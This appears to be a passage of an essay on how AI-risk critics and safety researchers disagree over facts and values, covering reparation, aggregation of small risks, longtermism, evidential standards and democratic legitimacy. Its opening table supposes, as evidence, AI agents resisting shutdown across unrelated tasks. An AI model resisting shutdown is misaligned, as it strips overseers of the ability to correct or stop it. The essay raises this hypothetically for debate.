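| Question | Should move a critic | Should move a safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How far will capability grow? | Models repeatedly invent training methods that researchers adopt, and each generation speeds up work on the next | Companies hand research to models and spend more for several years, yet scores stop rising on tests that still have room for improvement |
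| Will systems pursue unwanted aims? | Agents resist shutdown across many unrelated tasks, although nobody prompted or rewarded it | More capable models do this less and less, even when nothing suggests a test |
| Would checkpoints hold? | Companies or governments see a warning sign they had agreed on and carry on because of a rival | They repeatedly halt profitable systems at such signs, and their rivals do too |
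| Does work done now help? | Safeguards developed on today's models still work on much stronger ones | Safeguards fail with each new generation, despite years of research |

The same observation won't necessarily persuade both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group cared most about progress in aligning AI with human goals. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Relying on peers may be sensible, since trusted colleagues would probably have seen new evidence, but it could also leave everyone in a group waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

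## Which disagreements with safety researchers are about values

Suppose a critic and a safety researcher settle their factual disputes and agree on a 0.01 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive. The expected toll is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 deaths,

or about two thirds of the number of people who die on the world's roads in a year. The figure leaves out everyone who might be born later. It is also an average of two very different outcomes, since in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies.

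Suppose also that a fund can afford only one of two projects. It could pay lawyers for 500 people whom a government program has falsely accused of benefit fraud, or it could pay for research that lowers the risk of extinction from 0.0100 to 0.0099 percent. The research would save 8,000 lives in expectation. A critic who doubts that the research would work is disputing a fact, so assume that it would. The critic could still choose the lawyers for any of six reasons, and each is a normative crux:

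1. **Justice.** The government has already wronged the 500, which gives them a claim that possible future victims lack.
2. **Repair.** Anyone who helped to cause a harm has to put it right before doing good elsewhere.
3. **Aggregation.** Tiny reductions in risk for billions of people don't add up to something weightier than one ruined life.
4. **Track record.** Nobody should spend scarce money on the strength of a probability that no past cases support.
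5. **Burden of proof.** People who predict an unprecedented disaster have to prove their case first.
6. **Legitimacy.** Unelected experts and donors have no right to set society's priorities, even if their numbers are correct.

### Debts to people already wronged

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to judge work on AI harms by how much harm it prevents, but they say that accountability mainly serves another goal, justice for people whom AI systems have harmed. The philosopher W. D. Ross made a similar distinction in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he treated reparation as a duty separate from the duty to do good. Someone who has wrecked a neighbour's car can't cancel the debt by giving a larger sum to charity.

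Critics fear that fairness will have to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice." The fear is reasonable, because if 8,000 expected lives outweigh the claims of these 500 people, they will also outweigh the claims of the next 500, and the wait could last as long as research keeps reducing risk by that much.

A safety researcher can answer that extinction would kill the 500 along with everyone else and leave no court to hear their case. Anyone who cares about justice for them therefore has a reason to prevent extinction, so it isn't a concern only for privileged people. But this doesn't show that prevention should get the next dollar of funding.

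A debt is also owed by someone in particular. The government that ran the faulty program owes the 500 a remedy, and the company that sold it may owe them one too. A foundation that had no part in the program is choosing whom to help, so Ross's duty of reparation doesn't tell it to choose the lawyers. Money from AI companies is a harder case, because critics can argue that people harmed by OpenAI's products should have first claim on the OpenAI Foundation's money.

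Duties of this kind can also support work on preventing extinction. A company that trains a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on eight billion people who never agreed to it. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is at least as strict as the duty to compensate them afterwards. The public can then demand, as a matter of justice, that AI companies prevent extinction, and critics who blame corporate power have good reason to make the same demand.

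Urgency is a different reason for putting present harms first. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement by asking whether its signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Lazar and colleagues believed most signatories thought the danger was further off, in which case harms that people can reduce now should come first. Even someone who counts only expected deaths could accept this if safety research can wait. Whether it can wait depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive and how long the research will take, so this part of the dispute is about facts.

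### Adding up small chances

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a choice much like the fund's. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay either to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment, or for AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. Curran grants that it does more good on average, but denies that this settles what Arthur ought to do.

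To show that the two questions can have different answers, Curran imagines a bystander who sees a train heading for an unconscious man. The bystander can pull a lever to stop the train, but this would make every passenger late. Letting the man die seems wrong however many passengers there are, even though with enough of them the delays would add up to more harm than his death. One explanation is that no single person suffers the combined harm of the delays. Each passenger would only be late, whereas the man would die. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons. It suggests comparing claims one person at a time and helping the person whose claim is strongest.

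The fund's research would improve each person's chance of survival by one in a million. Each of the 500 accused might get back an income or a home. If the fund compares people's claims one at a time, the accused have the stronger claim, even though there are eight billion people on the other side. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) traces the modern debate to the philosopher John Taurek, who challenged the assumption that moral importance depends on how many people an action affects.

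The safety researcher's best reply is that governments could hardly function if they only compared people's claims one by one. A vaccination campaign or a safer road junction gives each person a very small benefit, and a state that never added up such benefits would have to spend the money on the worst-off patient instead. Even philosophers who are drawn to one-by-one comparison make exceptions. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) discusses a case from Johann Frick, a contractualist, who thinks an action is right only if one can justify it to every individual. A miner called Jones is trapped underground, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones. But he accepts that with enough other miners, perhaps 1,000, it would be right to let Jones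 die, and that explaining why takes some principle besides contractualism. A safety researcher can point out that reducing the risk from AI could benefit eight billion people, far more than Frick's exception requires.

Rüger also argues against giving people priority merely because we know who they are. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave their occupants slightly disfigured for life. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Score death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and full health as 10. Each hostage then has an average prospect of

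25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

if he shoots at the others. A theory that looks only at each person's prospects, as Frick's does, now lets the hostage in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change the answer. If he is right, the fund can't prefer the 500 just because it has their names and addresses. It would need to rely on the fact that someone wronged them.

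A critic has a good answer to the comparison with Jones, though. Mining accidents happen more or less separately, so with enough miners, a safer mine will almost certainly save somebody. Extinction is all or nothing, so adding more people doesn't make the research any likelier to save a life, and the chance that it will make no difference to anyone is 999,999 in a million. Curran explains that even theories that focus on whoever ends up dead discount a claim by how little an intervention changes the chance of that death. Switching to such a theory therefore doesn't rescue the research.

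If the critics refused to add up small claims, they would also have to give up part of their own agenda, because higher electricity bills, lost privacy and slightly worse information about elections are mostly small harms to a great many people. Arthur's ten dying patients would come before the 500 as well, so the principle favours whoever is in the worst trouble, and that trouble often has nothing to do with AI.

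Some philosophers take a middle position and add up people's claims only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one person from death, but sparing any number of passengers a delay cannot. On this view, improving each person's chance of survival by one in a million is probably too little to count against a ruined life. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent and safety research removed a hundredth of it, each person's chance would improve by one in a thousand, making their claim 1,000 times stronger. A critic and a safety researcher could therefore hold the same moral theory and reach opposite conclusions because they started from different probabilities.

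### Concern without longtermism

Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very far future. It rests largely on how many people might live then. Curran reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion or more, on what they consider a very conservative calculation. With that many people at stake, the fund's research is worth

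0.000001 × 100,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 lives

in expectation, which is 12,500 times the figure for people now alive. Almost any project that helps people today would lose to it.

Critics object to this way of thinking, and Gebru and Torres include longtermism among the TESCREAL ideologies. The objection has philosophical support, since Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. But the 800,000 expected deaths mentioned at the start included no future people, so a critic who rejects longtermism completely still has to explain why preventing those deaths should be a lower priority.

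Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that longtermism should have only a supporting role in how democratic governments deal with catastrophes. A policy based on it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject it. Governments could still fund projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, as long as people alive today were willing to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley make their main case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They price a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters at $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500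 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the programme would be worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after heavy discounting for the delay. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so this is mainly an argument for preparing for pandemics. But one can apply the same values to the example. If the 0.01 percent is the risk over the next decade, spending $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed about 8.5 percent of that risk, even counting only people in the United States.

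Shulman and Thornley have shown that concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism. But their argument uses cost-benefit analysis, which adds up small chances of harm, so it doesn't answer someone who objects to doing that. Their method also gives no extra weight to a death or loss that somebody caused unjustly. A critic with either objection would have to raise it against road safety budgets too, since those rely on the same method.

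### How much evidence is enough

Many people would rather act on a known probability than on a guess. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of 100 balls. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. A critic can similarly prefer to spend money where there are past cases to learn from, and that preference isn't obviously irrational.

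The same dislike of the unknown can also be a reason for caution. A person might put the chance that AI kills everyone at 0.01 percent because they are 99 percent sure it can't, and think the chance is one in a hundred if it can. Someone who hates that sort of uncertainty might spend more to remove it than the 0.01 percent average would justify.

Waiting for a track record isn't always possible. Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had large trials to go on. Over the whole programme, two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers' figure was far closer to the actual rate. Price admits the comparison is limited, because the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, and nobody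 has that kind of knowledge of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Critics may worry that anyone could demand money by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger promises an astronomical reward later in return for a wallet now. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can raise the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection but says the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Even 0.01 percent is 1,000 times the ceiling he took from commercial aviation. The research in the example changes the risk by only one in a million, which is closer to the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But people sensibly wear seat belts on short trips, where the chance that the belt will save them is even smaller.

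How strong the evidence must be also depends on what a mistake would cost. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real danger, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger is above

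F / (F + M).

A hospital that thinks a missed heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in bed should admit patients who have at least a 1 percent chance of a heart attack. A court that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. If the chance of danger is 0.01 percent, a precaution that would work is justified if missing the danger would be at least 9,999 times as bad as taking the precaution needlessly. An extra month of testing easily meets that standard, but a permanent halt to AI research might not if the research would have led to cures for common diseases.

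The probability in this formula is a fact, or at least an estimate of one, but F and M express values. Many arguments about evidence therefore mix facts and values. Two people can agree on everything that is known about AI and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on. Koçak and colleagues found this mixture in an argument by Marc Andreessen, who says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Their models classed that principle as a value, but classed his unstated premise, that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, as a factual claim. Alarming experiments might change his mind about the premise without changing his mind about the principle.

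International law has another standard, the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that enough leading experts are worried about AI to meet that threshold. It compares their position with that of the small island states, which said in the climate negotiations of the 1990s that they couldn't wait for conclusive proof. The comparison gives the argument only limited support, because expert worry is weaker evidence than the well-understood physics of greenhouse gases.

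Critics already want the seller of benefits software to prove that it works before a government buys it, rather than leave claimants to prove that it fails. If the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to release a risky product, the makers of the most advanced models should have to prove that those are safe, too. Lazar and colleagues, who put present harms first, also call for precaution about risks that nobody has seen yet. A critic who expects sellers to prove that benefits software works, but expects the people who warn about advanced models to prove that those models are dangerous, needs to explain the difference.

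### Who gets to decide

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda behind such spending was inadequate, and that limiting the dangers required a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies people and institutions along with machines. Their view is partly a factual claim about what works. But the question in their title, on whose terms AI should be made safe, would remain even if the technical agenda were excellent.

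The philosopher David Estlund separates being right from having authority. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation is needed, but can't perform it without the patient's consent. Similarly, a safety researcher could be right about the 0.01 percent and still lack the authority to decide what everyone else should give up because of it.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) direct this argument mainly at the companies. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few people at a few firms to choose to pursue a technology that would change everyone's life. They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, and cite human cloning as a case where societies held back. Inviting the public to comment on a chatbot's rules doesn't satisfy them, because the company still chooses the questions. They would also worry about AGI that did exactly what it was told. If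 it governed better than people do, officials would be tempted to hand over one task after another, and eventually the choice of priorities. Someone who cares only about survival and welfare might regard that as a success, but Lazar and Pascal would see it as the end of democracy.

Safety researchers can reply that warning people is different from giving orders, and that many of them are asking governments to take the decision away from the companies. Waiting for a public mandate wouldn't be neutral, because the companies would keep building without one. Private donors also set priorities on both sides. The public elected neither the ten foundations behind Humanity AI nor the funders of AI safety. A critic who objects to donors' power as such should want public bodies to decide how to fund both kinds of work.

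Two hypothetical votes can help show how much legitimacy matters to each side. In the first, citizens' assemblies around the world hear the arguments and choose the research over the lawyers. A critic who objected only to unelected experts would have to accept the result, but one who believes the government owes the 500 a remedy would not have to, since courts exist partly to protect people's claims against majorities. In the second, the voters of one country choose to build the dangerous system and accept the 0.01 percent risk. A safety researcher who had called for a democratic decision would have got one, but most of the eight billion people exposed to the risk would have had no vote.
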